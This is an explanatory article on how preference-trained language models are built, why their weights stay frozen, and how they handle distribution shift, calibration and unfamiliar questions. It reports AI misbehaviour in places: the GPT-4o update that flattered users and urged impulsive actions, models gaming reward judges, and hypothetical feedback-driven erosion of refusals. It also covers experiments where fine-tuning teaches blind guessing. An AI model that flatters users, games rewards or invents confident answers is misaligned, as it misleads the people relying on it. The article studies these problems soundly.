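# Adaptation and uncertainty in preference-trained language models after deployment

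## Preference training, frozen weights and distribution shift

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that first learned to predict text and then received further training, much of it aimed at producing answers that people prefer. Training sets the model's weights, which are billions of numbers. When the developer serves the model to the public, these weights stay the same from one user to the next.

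Users ask about things the training data never covered, and the world changes after the developer collects the data. The model still answers, usually as fluently as when it is correct. In practice, it matters how far the model can adjust to such questions while its weights stay the same, and whether its confidence drops when its answers are wrong. Both depend on how developers build these models.

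### From base model to assistant

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer runs a very large body of text through the network and adjusts the weights to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. The result is a base model, which only continues text. Given a question, it may answer or add more questions, because web pages contain both. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed to this gap between predicting a web page and doing what a user asks in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which introduced InstructGPT, OpenAI's retrained version of GPT-3. Current pipelines have moved beyond this training method, but it remains the easiest one to follow.

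Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model still learns by next-token prediction, but on prompts paired with good answers. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts, with demonstrations written by hired contractors. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an open recipe from Amazon, used about nine million examples from public datasets, many with answers generated by other models.

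Writing good answers is slow, and judging them is easier. So the next step collects comparisons. OpenAI's contractors, about 40 people, ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt; a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. The team then fitted a preference model, a network that reads a prompt x and an answer y and returns a single number r(x,y), the reward. (Many papers call it a reward model.) The link between rewards and human choices is the Bradley–Terry formula. If y_w is the answer the labeller chose and y_l the one the labeller passed over, then

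P(y_w preferred to y_l | x) = σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

When two answers have equal rewards, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of two points raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 88%, and a lead of four raises it to 98%. Fitting the preference model adjusts its weights so that the choices labellers made get high probability.

The formula uses only the difference between two rewards. Adding five points to every answer's reward changes no prediction, so a reward of 3 has no meaning by itself and does not mean "true". The data are also relative. Lambert notes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook, that the chosen answer is often just better than the alternatives, and that every answer in a comparison can be wrong. Suppose two answers both give the wrong year for a treaty and the labeller picks the better organised one.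 The preference model learns from that pair in the same way as from a pair in which the chosen answer is correct.

Labellers also disagree. In the InstructGPT project they agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Preference models predicted the choices of the labellers whose data they had trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and the choices of other labellers with 69.6% accuracy. The drop of only about three points is encouraging but limited evidence, because the new labellers came through the same vendors and saw the same kinds of prompt.

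### The objective

The last step tunes the language model toward answers with high reward. Write π for the model in training, which assigns a probability π(y|x) to each answer, and π_ref for a fixed copy of the model it started from, usually the one that supervised fine-tuning produced. The objective is to

maximise E[r(x,y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref).

The first term is the average reward over training prompts and over answers sampled from π. The second is a penalty for moving away from the starting model, π_ref. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over answers sampled from π, so it grows when the model often gives answers that the starting model rarely gave. An answer whose probability has risen from 1% to 10% contributes a log ratio of 2.3. This subtracts 0.23 points of reward when β = 0.1 and 2.3 points when β = 1. A larger β therefore keeps the model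 closer to the starting model.

The preference model is an approximation fitted to a limited set of comparisons, so an optimiser will find answers that score well without being good. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty on drift to limit this overoptimisation. They trained the language model by reinforcement learning: it generates an answer, the preference model scores it, and an algorithm shifts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

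Direct preference optimisation (DPO) aims at the same target by a shorter route. The objective above has an exact solution, which ties the reward of an answer to the ratio between π and π_ref. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the consequence: one can put that ratio into the Bradley–Terry formula where the reward used to stand, and train the language model on the comparisons directly. For each pair, DPO minimises

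−log σ( β·log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β·log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] ).

DPO training raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the starting model. It needs no separate preference model, and its loss still includes the penalty through π_ref and β. DPO and RLHF are both preference training, but standard DPO learns from a fixed set of answer pairs and generates no answers during training, whereas RLHF keeps sampling new answers from the model as it changes.

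Current models also get reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, where a program computes the reward by comparing a mathematical result with the known answer or running the model's code against tests. Chang and colleagues put supervised fine-tuning first, then reinforcement learning on reasoning, coding, instruction following and three kinds of tool use, and RLHF last. They ordered the stages mainly by how easily a model can game the reward. A judge of open-ended writing is easier to game than a test suite, so the model spends as little time as possible training against that judge. The RLHF stage raised the win rate on the hard prompts of Arena-Hard v2, a benchmark of open-ended requests, from 83.1% to 89.1%, and on its creative writing prompts from 38.6% to 53.0%.

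Not all training uses the KL penalty in the textbook objective. Lambert's *Lecture 10*, the slides for a later chapter of the same book, lists 2026 recipes for tool-using models, including GLM-5 and Kimi K3, that drop the KL term entirely (β = 0). One reason he gives is that checkable rewards are much less prone to overoptimisation. So a result derived from the objective with a positive β applies to preference training, but may not apply to the rest of the same model's training.

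Only outlines of how the leading commercial models were trained are public. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, describes pretraining followed by post-training and mentions crowd workers who do "preference selection". Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) lists preference data among the training material. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a launch announcement, credits work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. These outlines don't show how much of a model's behaviour comes from each training stage, which limits what experiments on small open models can establish about the large closed ones.

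### What "frozen" means

In *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026) call the traditional arrangement "train-then-infer", in which developers optimise a model, freeze it at deployment and expect it to perform without further modification. A frozen model's weights do not change while it serves users.

The weights are fixed, but the prompt differs with every request. Besides the user's last message, it contains the earlier turns of the conversation, the developer's instructions, and perhaps a document. The network uses its weights and the prompt to compute activations, the intermediate numbers in each layer, and from these the probability of each possible next token. Sampling from these probabilities adds some chance, so the same weights and prompt can give different answers.

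If a user writes that her sister's name is Ana, with one n, the model spells it correctly for the rest of the conversation because the correction is now part of the prompt at every turn. This is in-context learning, which changes the model's behaviour without changing its weights. A new conversation starts without the correction unless the application has saved a note and adds it to the prompt. Other users don't benefit from the correction.

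A model's weights stay frozen only between releases. Developers collect feedback from everyday use, such as a thumbs-up or a choice between two answers, and Lambert notes that some train later models on it. Niu and colleagues distinguish this from learning during use, because the improvement comes from a separate offline process and does not help the deployed system when it encounters the problem. They also distinguish changes to a model's state from extra computation, such as sampling twenty answers and taking the most common one, which a frozen model can do. One reason to freeze the weights is to keep test results valid. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in its system card on the final snapshot, and those results describe the product only as long as the snapshot stays the same.

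### Three ways in which use differs from training

Distribution shift is a difference between training and use, either in the inputs or in the correct answers to them. A model can perform well under one form of shift and fail under another.

A deployed model may receive inputs unlike those it was trained on, even when the right answer is the same. For example, a plumber might ask about a leaking valve in regional dialect and trade slang, when the training text on valves was mostly in textbook English. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT sometimes followed instructions in other languages, although over 96% of its post-training data was in English. Pretraining had covered those languages, and post-training in English carried over to them in some cases.

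Sometimes the facts change while the question stays the same, as when an election changes the answer to "Who is the mayor of my town?" Claude Opus 5 has a knowledge cutoff of May 2026, so its weights hold nothing about the result of an election that September. Rules can also change. Lambert recounts a 2025 study by Chu and colleagues in which a model learned a card game with the jack, queen and king each worth 10, then was tested with them worth 11, 12 and 13. In a second task, navigation through street scenes, the directions changed from compass points to left and right. Accuracy under the new rule was initially 80.8%; reinforcement learning raised it to 91.8%, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 1.3%. The method of post-training evidently matters a great deal for this kind of shift. But these tasks had a checkable goal, and a general skill could carry over to the new rule, whereas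 a model cannot work out the new mayor's name from general skill.

The mix of questions can also shift while each question remains familiar. For example, 2% of a help service's questions might concern tax until the last week before the filing deadline, when the share rises to 40%. If the model gets 95% of ordinary questions and 70% of tax questions right, its overall accuracy drops from 94.5% to 85%, even though neither the model nor any fact has changed.

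A mismatch of this last kind can be present from the start. Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT with GPT-3 models fine-tuned on two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0. Labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers to the FLAN model's 78% of the time and to the T0 model's 79% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this partly to the mix of tasks. Such collections consist mostly of classification and question answering, which are easy to grade, but these made up only about 18% of what customers asked for, while open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57%. Training on customers' own prompts narrows the gap but does not close it permanently. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) observes that feedback data should resemble what the model will meet in deployment, and that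 nothing guarantees this when the data come from whatever conversations people happen to have.

A question can be new to the preference data without being new to the pretraining data. Pretraining covers an enormous range of text, while the InstructGPT comparisons covered 33,000 prompts. A question about a rare beetle, for example, may be well covered by what the base model learned but very different from anything the preference model has scored.

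### Odd wording and missing knowledge

How unusual an input looks can be a poor guide to whether a model can answer it. Most current models would correctly answer "wot iz teh kapitel of frans, anser in pirate", which looks very little like an encyclopaedia, because the base model has the knowledge it needs. The question "In what year did the bakery on Mill Street in our village open?" is perfectly grammatical, and the training data contain thousands of questions with the same form, but they don't contain the fact needed to answer it.

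The term *unfamiliar input* is best kept for the second case, a query that needs knowledge the base model lacks, even if its form is ordinary. The distinction matters in practice because a filter that looks for strange wording would block the pirate query but not the bakery query.

A hallucination is a plausible statement that is false or unsupported but presented as known. A model that answers "1931" to the bakery question with no sign of doubt has hallucinated, even if the date happens to be right, because it had no evidence for it. The answer "I have no record of this, but many village bakeries of that type date from the 1930s" is not a hallucination, because the model makes clear what evidence it has. A model that presents last year's mayor as the current one has also hallucinated, even though the name is outdated rather than invented.

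Older work often uses "hallucination" more narrowly. Ouyang and colleagues counted hallucinations only on closed-domain tasks, such as summarising a text, where the output should contain only information from the input. InstructGPT hallucinated in 21% of cases and GPT-3 in 41%. The post-trained model therefore stayed closer to the document it was given, but these figures don't cover cases like the bakery question, where there is no document.

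Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and the right information, such as the bakery's licence, would remove it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the question itself. Nobody can say how a fair coin will land, and "When did the war end?" has several good answers until the user says which war. Both kinds can make a model's answers vary from one sample to the next, but the remedies differ. The model should ask the user to clarify an ambiguous question, but if it lacks knowledge, it should find a source or abstain (decline to answer).

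### Calibration and ranking

Most proposed safeguards give each answer a confidence score between 0 and 1. The score may come from token probabilities, a percentage the model writes out, or a separate detector. People want two different things from any such score.

One is calibration, agreement between confidence and accuracy: of the answers given with 80% confidence, 80% are right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Sort the answers into groups with similar confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each group by its share of the answers:

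ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in group b and N the total. Here is the calculation for ten answers, six of them right.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 0.60 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 0.30 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.04 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.21. Average confidence over all ten answers is 0.69 and accuracy is 0.60. These differ by only 0.09 because the model is too confident in the top group and not confident enough in the other two, and these errors partly cancel in the averages, though not in the ECE. ECE depends on how one groups the answers, so values from different papers are comparable only with care.

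People also want wrong answers to look more doubtful than right ones. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures this. It is the chance that the signal ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The ten answers in the table form 24 pairs of one wrong and one right answer, and the wrong answer has the lower confidence in 12.5 of them, counting ties as half. The AUROC is therefore 0.52, so this confidence is nearly useless for finding the errors.

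A confidence signal can do very well on AUROC and badly on ECE, or the reverse. Suppose a model gives its six right answers a confidence of 0.99 and its four wrong answers 0.90. Every wrong answer ranks below every right one, so the AUROC is 1, and a rule that withholds everything under 0.95 would catch all the errors. But the 90% figure misleads users, because all four answers that carry it are wrong. With one group for each confidence value, the ECE is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.90, or about 0.37. If the model instead gives all ten answers a confidence of 0.60, its ECE is zero and its AUROC is 0.5. The confidence then matches the model's average accuracy but doesn't help users decide which answers to check.

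Poor calibration with good ranking is the easier fault to repair. A developer can use answers with known outcomes to relabel the scores, so that 0.90 becomes something close to zero, and any relabelling that keeps the order leaves the AUROC unchanged. But the repair depends on the questions the developer had at the time. If the help service's model gives every answer a confidence of 0.945 and its accuracy in an ordinary week is 94.5%, the ECE is zero. If accuracy falls to 85% in the week before the tax deadline, the model still displays a confidence of 0.945 and the ECE rises to 0.095.

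## Why the weights stay fixed and what a prompt can still change

The help service's model has frozen weights, so it does not learn from customers' complaints about its wrong answers. In the week before the tax deadline, when its accuracy falls, it handles thousands of tax questions, but handling them does not improve its answers the next morning.

### Why developers freeze the weights

Serving a model and training it are different computations. During serving, the network runs forward once for each new token, and the server can discard most of the activations. Training also requires a loss, which measures how wrong an output was, and a gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. Computing the gradient means keeping the activations of every layer and working backward through the network, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward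 run. The usual training algorithms also store two extra numbers per weight. Ordinary serving computes no gradients. Many users also share one copy of the weights, so training on one customer's correction would change the answers for everyone unless the developer kept separate weights for that customer.

Even if computing gradients took no resources, the developer would lack reliable labels. Someone who asks when the village bakery opened can't correct a wrong answer of "1931", because they don't know the year. They may well click thumbs-up because the answer was quick and friendly. If they click thumbs-down, the developer learns that something was wrong but not which year was right. Some users would also mislead the model on purpose. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, points out that bad actors could easily make a model racist if it updated on every piece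 of feedback.

New learning can also damage old learning. A network stores tax law and French in overlapping sets of weights, so an update that improves its tax answers also changes weights that other answers rely on. Researchers call a severe loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for AI agents, traces the observation to experiments on small networks in 1989.

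Fixed weights also keep test results valid. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) bases its argument on this point. It uses the hypothetical example of a coding assistant that passes its safety tests and then updates its weights whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. When it refuses a request, some users object that they are security professionals, and many of them are. An update rule that rewards user satisfaction therefore makes refusals rarer, even though nobody has attacked the system. After six months, the assistant's weights are no longer the ones that were tested.

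The assistant's learned refusals are stored in the same weights as its coding skill, and nothing protects them from updates. A developer can delete a harmful document from a database that the model consults, but has no reliable way to remove a harmful pattern from the weights. The Oxford essay suggests limiting how far a model may drift from its tested state before it is automatically retested, and logging what each update taught it. It acknowledges that none of these remedies is fully developed.

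The scenarios are hypothetical, and the essay does not measure how fast a real model would drift. A developer could also test each new set of weights before serving it. That would answer much of the objection, provided the tests catch the faults that user feedback introduces.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had such tests in place when it released a faulty update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal computed from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the combined model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Researchers call this tendency to please users "sycophancy".

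OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback probably added to the shift, because people sometimes favour the more agreeable answer. The company called this an early assessment and did not estimate how much each change contributed.

OpenAI's offline evaluations had looked good, and so had an A/B test in which a small share of users tried the new version. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and launched based on the user data. The A/B test relied partly on the same kind of clicks that training had rewarded, so it was poorly suited to finding faults in that feedback.

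The rollout finished on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday the problem was clear. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT places before every conversation, as a quick way to reduce the harm. On Monday it began the full repair, restoring the earlier version's weights, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could do this easily because its updates come as separate versions.

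OpenAI also saw cases in which a user's saved memory made the sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Saved memory works through the prompt, so a test of a frozen model with an empty memory can miss behaviour that appears after months of use. The Oxford argument therefore makes frozen systems look somewhat more constant than they are.

So GPT-4o did learn from its users, but in batches. OpenAI released five major updates in the year after the model's launch in May 2024, about one every ten weeks, each with new post-training and evaluation. Other companies sell tools that shorten the cycle. Datawizz (2026), which provides businesses with specialised models, announced a product that turns edited replies and reopened support tickets into training data, fine-tunes a model on them, and tests each update against current traffic before release. Customers choose how often it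 runs, and the company calls it "configurable, not always-on". The help service could use such a tool to prepare for next year's deadline, and perhaps to improve within the week, but the announcement gives no accuracy figures.

### Does it matter that the weights are fixed?

Continual learning is the ability to keep learning from experience without losing earlier skills. In June 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called its absence a "huge huge problem" and predicted that nobody would solve it within the next few years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with him some months later. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in August 2025 that his company had some evidence that the problem was easier than it seems. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

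Transformer also presents the views of two writers who think less depends on the answer. Lambert expects that scaling up present systems will produce something indistinguishable from how people learn. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that models stuck at roughly their current level, without continual learning, would still transform the world.

Much of this disagreement is about whether written notes can substitute for updating the weights. A new employee who writes down every correction and rereads the file each morning will stop repeating many mistakes. But some skills, such as judging which customer is about to cancel, come from thousands of small adjustments that nobody could write down. If much of the useful knowledge in a job is like this, frozen weights limit how good an assistant can become at it, but if most of it fits into notes, they are only an inconvenience.

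With almost three months of 2026 left, Douglas's prediction has not yet come true on the public evidence, at least if a solution means leading models that keep updating their weights as they work. According to the Oxford essay in January, continual learning at scale had not arrived for frontier models and was still some way off. *Continual Learning Exam*, published in October, tested 17 combinations of model and harness (the software around a model that assembles its prompts, runs its tools and saves its files) with all weights frozen. In the paper's notation, learning from an experience e changes (θ, s) to (θ, s′), where the weights θ stay the same and only the saved state s changes.

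The benchmark has 120 tasks from 89 professional roles, each consisting of five assignments that build on one another. Agents could save notes and reusable skills, and in one setting they received feedback after a failed attempt and could try again. The best system, Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the 600 assignments and finished 23.3% of the tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in the company's Codex harness, passed 33.2% of the assignments.

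*Continual Learning Exam* comes closest to testing the 2026 predictions, but its scores mix several abilities. An agent that fails one level also loses every level above it, because it never reaches them. It may fail because it forgot an earlier lesson or because the assignment was too hard. Feedback and a second attempt raised completion by a median of 5.3 points, but part of that gain may come from correcting one piece of work rather than from anything the agent carried forward. The results fit the view that notes already help a good deal but are far from enough.

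### How a prompt changes a frozen model

Language models can learn from a prompt because they are trained to predict the next token. A model that has to predict the fourth line of a price list does better if it uses the first three. If a user pastes in three invoices with dates written as 07-Oct-26, the model becomes more likely to use that format when it writes a fourth. OpenAI's GPT-3 first demonstrated this kind of learning on a large scale in 2020.

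*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) describes adapting to a prompt as updating a belief on evidence. The model starts with expectations about what kind of text could come next, and the examples in the prompt should shift them. Suppose a model has to guess whether a user wants formal or casual letters and starts out 90% sure of formal. The user supplies casual letters, each four times as likely to come from someone who wants casual letters as from someone who wants formal ones. The odds of casual start at 1 to 9 and rise to 16 to 9 after two letters, a probability of 64%. A model that started out 99% sure of formal would reach only 14% after the same two letters, and 72% after four. Real models don't follow this arithmetic exactly, but it shows how a strong starting expectation can outweigh the evidence in a prompt.

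Examples help when the model already has the skill it needs, but if it lacks a fact, the prompt has to supply it. In retrieval-augmented generation, which researchers at Meta introduced in 2020, software automatically searches a collection of documents for passages that match the question and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. ChatGPT's web search works this way. A frozen model can name the mayor elected last month if its prompt includes a current page from the town hall, and it could give the year the bakery opened if the collection included the parish archive.

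The context window, the amount of text a model can process at once, limits this method. Transformer puts the window of Google's older Gemini 1.5 Pro at roughly two million tokens, or about 25 novels, and several current models have windows of one to two million. A help service that handles 10,000 conversations a day, at 500 tokens each, produces five million tokens daily. Software must therefore select what the model sees, and the model can't use a correction that the software fails to find. Notes saved from earlier sessions also take up space in the window, and the model uses more computation each time it reads them.

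The prompt can also contradict information stored in the weights. A company's manual may define "net revenue" differently from every textbook in the training data. The model then has to follow one page of text over an association it was trained on thousands of times.

### Tests with new material

The benchmark *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, February 2026) measures how well models learn from a prompt when their stored knowledge cannot supply the answer. Experts wrote or assembled 500 contexts containing new or very rare knowledge, including the legal system of an invented country, a made-up programming language, altered historical events and recent product manuals. Models must apply this material in 1,899 tasks, for instance by deciding a case under the invented laws. Without the context, a model solved under 1% of the tasks, which confirms that stored knowledge is of almost no use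 for them.

When given the context, ten leading models solved 17.2% of the tasks on average. GPT-5.1 did best at 23.7%. Scores were lowest, averaging 11.8%, on tasks where models had to infer a law from experimental data or reason within a simulated environment. In many failures, the model ignored information in the context. A longer context window would not have helped, because the contexts averaged about 10,000 tokens and never exceeded 65,000, far below current limits.

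According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI benchmarks, a task counts as solved only if the answer meets all its criteria, and the average task has about 17. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* that GPT-5.1 met 76% of the criteria but solved only 22.6% of the tasks in their own run. They describe most failures as near misses, but their numbers only partly support this, since 281 tasks, about a fifth of the failures, missed a single criterion.

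In those 281 cases, three-quarters of the missed criteria concerned local rules rather than facts. In one example, a 40,000-token prompt describes a stream of events and asks the model to log anomalies. The model notices that an event number is missing but omits the exact warning label the document requires for such gaps. Users' questions seldom mention rules of this kind. Zhong and colleagues tried twelve methods of retrieval, self-correction and checking, and none beat a plain prompt by more than one percentage point. A likely reason is that a search based on the question finds passages on the same topic but misses the labeling rule, which appears elsewhere.

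GPT-5.1 solved more of the tasks (28.1%) when the researchers had it list the rules in the context before answering, then check its draft against the list and repair it. With rule lists from other tasks, it scored lower than with a plain prompt, so the content of the list mattered, not just the extra steps. The model's own lists covered 94.4% of the criteria about local rules. It could evidently find most of the rules when asked, so much of the remaining difficulty must lie in applying them all at once.

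All ten models in the original comparison date from 2025, and the newer ones did not always do better. GPT-5.2 scored 18.1%, below GPT-5.1. The top score of 23.7% should not be taken as the limit for models of late 2026, because adaptation has improved greatly on another test, ARC-AGI-3, which puts models into unfamiliar games. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, a model has to carry what it learned on one level over to the next. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the best model at the test's release in March 2026 scored 0.5%. In September the foundation reported, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard test software and, on the same day, 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing context. Most of that gap presumably comes from how the software kept earlier play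 and presented it to the model. However, an invented legal code, unlike a game, does not give immediate reactions to every move.

Models also improve over hours of work in one environment. *EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed research group, followed five models through twelve hours on 134 tasks and fitted the average score at time t with the curve

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β),

where S_max is the ceiling, t_mid the time at which the model reaches half of it, and β (unrelated to the β of preference training) the steepness. For Claude Opus 4.8 the ceiling was 0.55 and the halfway time 0.8 hours, which gives a score of about 0.30 after one hour and 0.51 after twelve. More hours also mean more attempts and more finished work, so the curve overstates the part that comes from learning. It also flattens: by the twelfth hour the model was close to its ceiling.

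### When post-training weakens the response to a prompt

Preference training can make a model less responsive to its context, as the example of the letters suggests. The objective from the textbook recipe has the exact solution

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. If every answer that expresses one view earns at least Δ more reward than every answer that expresses the opposite view, training multiplies the odds in its favour by at least exp(Δ/β). With a reward gap of 0.5 and β = 0.1, the factor is 148. A starting model that was evenly divided then expresses the favoured view more than 99% of the time.

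This formula describes the model's default answer to a prompt that mentions no preference. It applies to each prompt separately, so it does not imply that the model will fail when a user explicitly asks for the other view. Experiments are needed to determine whether it does.

Sorensen and colleagues compared base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families with their publicly released instruction-tuned versions. They drew more than 90 tasks from over 40 data sources. Many of the tasks required the model to adapt to one person or one distribution, for example by predicting a person's next survey answer from earlier answers shown in the prompt. Among 76 comparisons, the post-trained model was significantly less accurate in 35 and more accurate in 7. On eight ordinary tests of ability, by contrast, post-training raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2. Sorensen and colleagues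 therefore distinguish between two uses of a prompt. A prompt can bring out an existing ability, and this use survives post-training. It can also provide new information to override the model's expectations, which they call in-context steerability.

The losses in accuracy were often small. On answers from individuals in the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, Gemma's accuracy fell from 42.1% to 40.4%. The probability the model assigned to the person's actual answer fell much more, from a typical value of about 22% to under 2%. An overly strong starting expectation would produce this pattern, and Sorensen and colleagues list it among several possible explanations. Released models have gone through many kinds of training, so the comparison cannot show which stage caused these drops.

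Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested whether a prompt could still change a model's answers after they had trained it toward one end of a cultural scale, such as individualism versus collectivism. They used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, one for each end of the scale. For each of six scales, they trained one copy of a model toward each end, using GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4. They then described one of the two values in the prompt and instructed the model to answer accordingly. A question counted as steerable only if the model followed the instruction in both directions, so a model that always gave the trained answer would score zero.

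The models started out highly steerable. As training went on, they gave the trained answer by default almost everywhere, and their steerability declined, even on topics left out of the training. The same happened with supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and DPO, and a weaker KL penalty made steerability decline more. (Dierking and colleagues write β for the inverse of the β used here, so in their paper a larger β means a weaker penalty.) When the models wrote free answers instead of choosing between two options, steerability lasted longer but eventually declined too.

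A model that doesn't follow such an instruction might understand it and still give its trained answer. To check this, Dierking and colleagues kept the prompt the same but asked only which of the two answers expressed the described value. On most questions where steering failed, the model got this wrong too. It had largely lost the ability to recognise the answer the user wanted, and refusal accounted for only a small share of the failures.

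The researchers then briefly trained the Llama-3.1 models whose steerability had dropped to nearly zero on recognition questions alone. Recognition and steerability both rose above 90% on new questions, while the default answers mostly stayed the same. This is encouraging because a developer could keep a chosen default and still let users override it. It doesn't prove that the loss of recognition caused the loss of steerability, since the two kinds of prompt use similar wording and practice on one may have carried over to the other. One-sided training on a single value is also much cruder than training a commercial assistant on a mixture of goals.

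Both experiments deal mainly with views, tastes and distributions of answers. Neither shows that preference training makes it harder for a model to take in a new fact, such as a mayor's name on a retrieved page. *CL-bench* cannot settle this because it did not compare base models with their post-trained versions. A deployed model's weights stay fixed, but its behaviour can change a great deal when the prompt contains the right information, so the common complaint that deployed models cannot adapt is only partly true.

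## How unfamiliar inputs lead to invented answers

A model asked what year a village bakery opened has to respond even if neither its weights nor the prompt contains the answer. It might name a year, give a rough range or decline to answer. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) argued in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* that the response depends largely on how the model was fine-tuned to respond to other questions it could not answer.

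### The blind guess

Suppose the fine-tuning data contain several hundred questions about when shops opened, each paired with the right year. The base model already associates a famous department store with its opening year, so fine-tuning only has to bring that association out. The model has no such association for an obscure village shop, but it can still reduce its loss on such shops by learning that the answers are all years, mostly between 1890 and 1960. When a user later asks when an unfamiliar bakery opened, the model gives a year from that range, such as 1931.

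Kang and colleagues call this response an intelligent "blind guess" and define it as

P_unf = argmin_P Σ L(P, s_i),

where the sum runs over the unfamiliar examples in the fine-tuning data. Here s_i is the training signal for example i, either a target answer or a rule for rewarding answers, and L is the loss. P is a single distribution over responses that ignores the question, so P_unf is the best a model can do on these examples with no knowledge of what they ask about. In supervised fine-tuning, it matches the mix of target answers. If the target for every obscure shop had been "I don't know", the blind guess would be "I don't know". In reinforcement learning, it is the response with the highest average reward.

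Kang and colleagues hypothesize that a model learns this response during fine-tuning and moves toward it as questions become less familiar. Few real questions are completely unfamiliar, though. A person who had never heard of either business would still guess a later year for a video rental shop than for a blacksmith, and a model might too. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their account covers entirely unfamiliar questions and leaves open how models answer partly familiar ones.

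### Experiments with Llama 2 7B

The team used Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta, and two question sets. MMLU has exam questions with four options, and TriviaQA has general-knowledge questions with short answers. They measured how unfamiliar each question was by first putting it to the base model. A TriviaQA question in the fine-tuning data counted as unfamiliar if more than 6 of 12 sampled answers were wrong. An MMLU question counted as unfamiliar if the base model gave the correct option a probability below about 70%, a loose threshold that includes many questions that were only partly unfamiliar.

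Researchers fine-tuned two models on MMLU by supervised learning. The only difference was in the target answers to unfamiliar questions, which were spread evenly over A, B, C and D for the first model and split evenly between B and C for the second. Both models favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the test questions became less familiar, the first model approached a probability of one quarter for each letter, while the second split its probability between B and C, whatever the right answer was. The second model learned this split because it lowers the training loss. When B and C are each the target half the time, giving each a probability of 50% produces a loss of −log 0.5 = 0.69 per question, compared with 1.39 for spreading the probability evenly over all four letters.

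An experiment on TriviaQA compared three models. The first was trained to give the correct answer to every question, and it gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. The second was trained to respond "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions, and it abstained more often as the test questions became less familiar. The third was trained on just as many "I don't know" responses, but they were assigned to questions regardless of familiarity, and it abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar test questions. Examples of abstention therefore help only if they are paired with questions the base model can't answer, so a list of such questions made for one model may not suit another.

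For the reinforcement learning experiments, the models could either answer or abstain (on MMLU, by choosing a fifth option, E). A right answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3. In one version, abstaining also lost 3 points, and in the other it scored 0. A blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, so its average reward is

0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × (−3) = −1.75.

That is better than −3 but worse than 0. As the hypothesis predicts, the models that lost 3 points for abstaining increasingly guessed on unfamiliar questions, and the models that lost nothing increasingly abstained.

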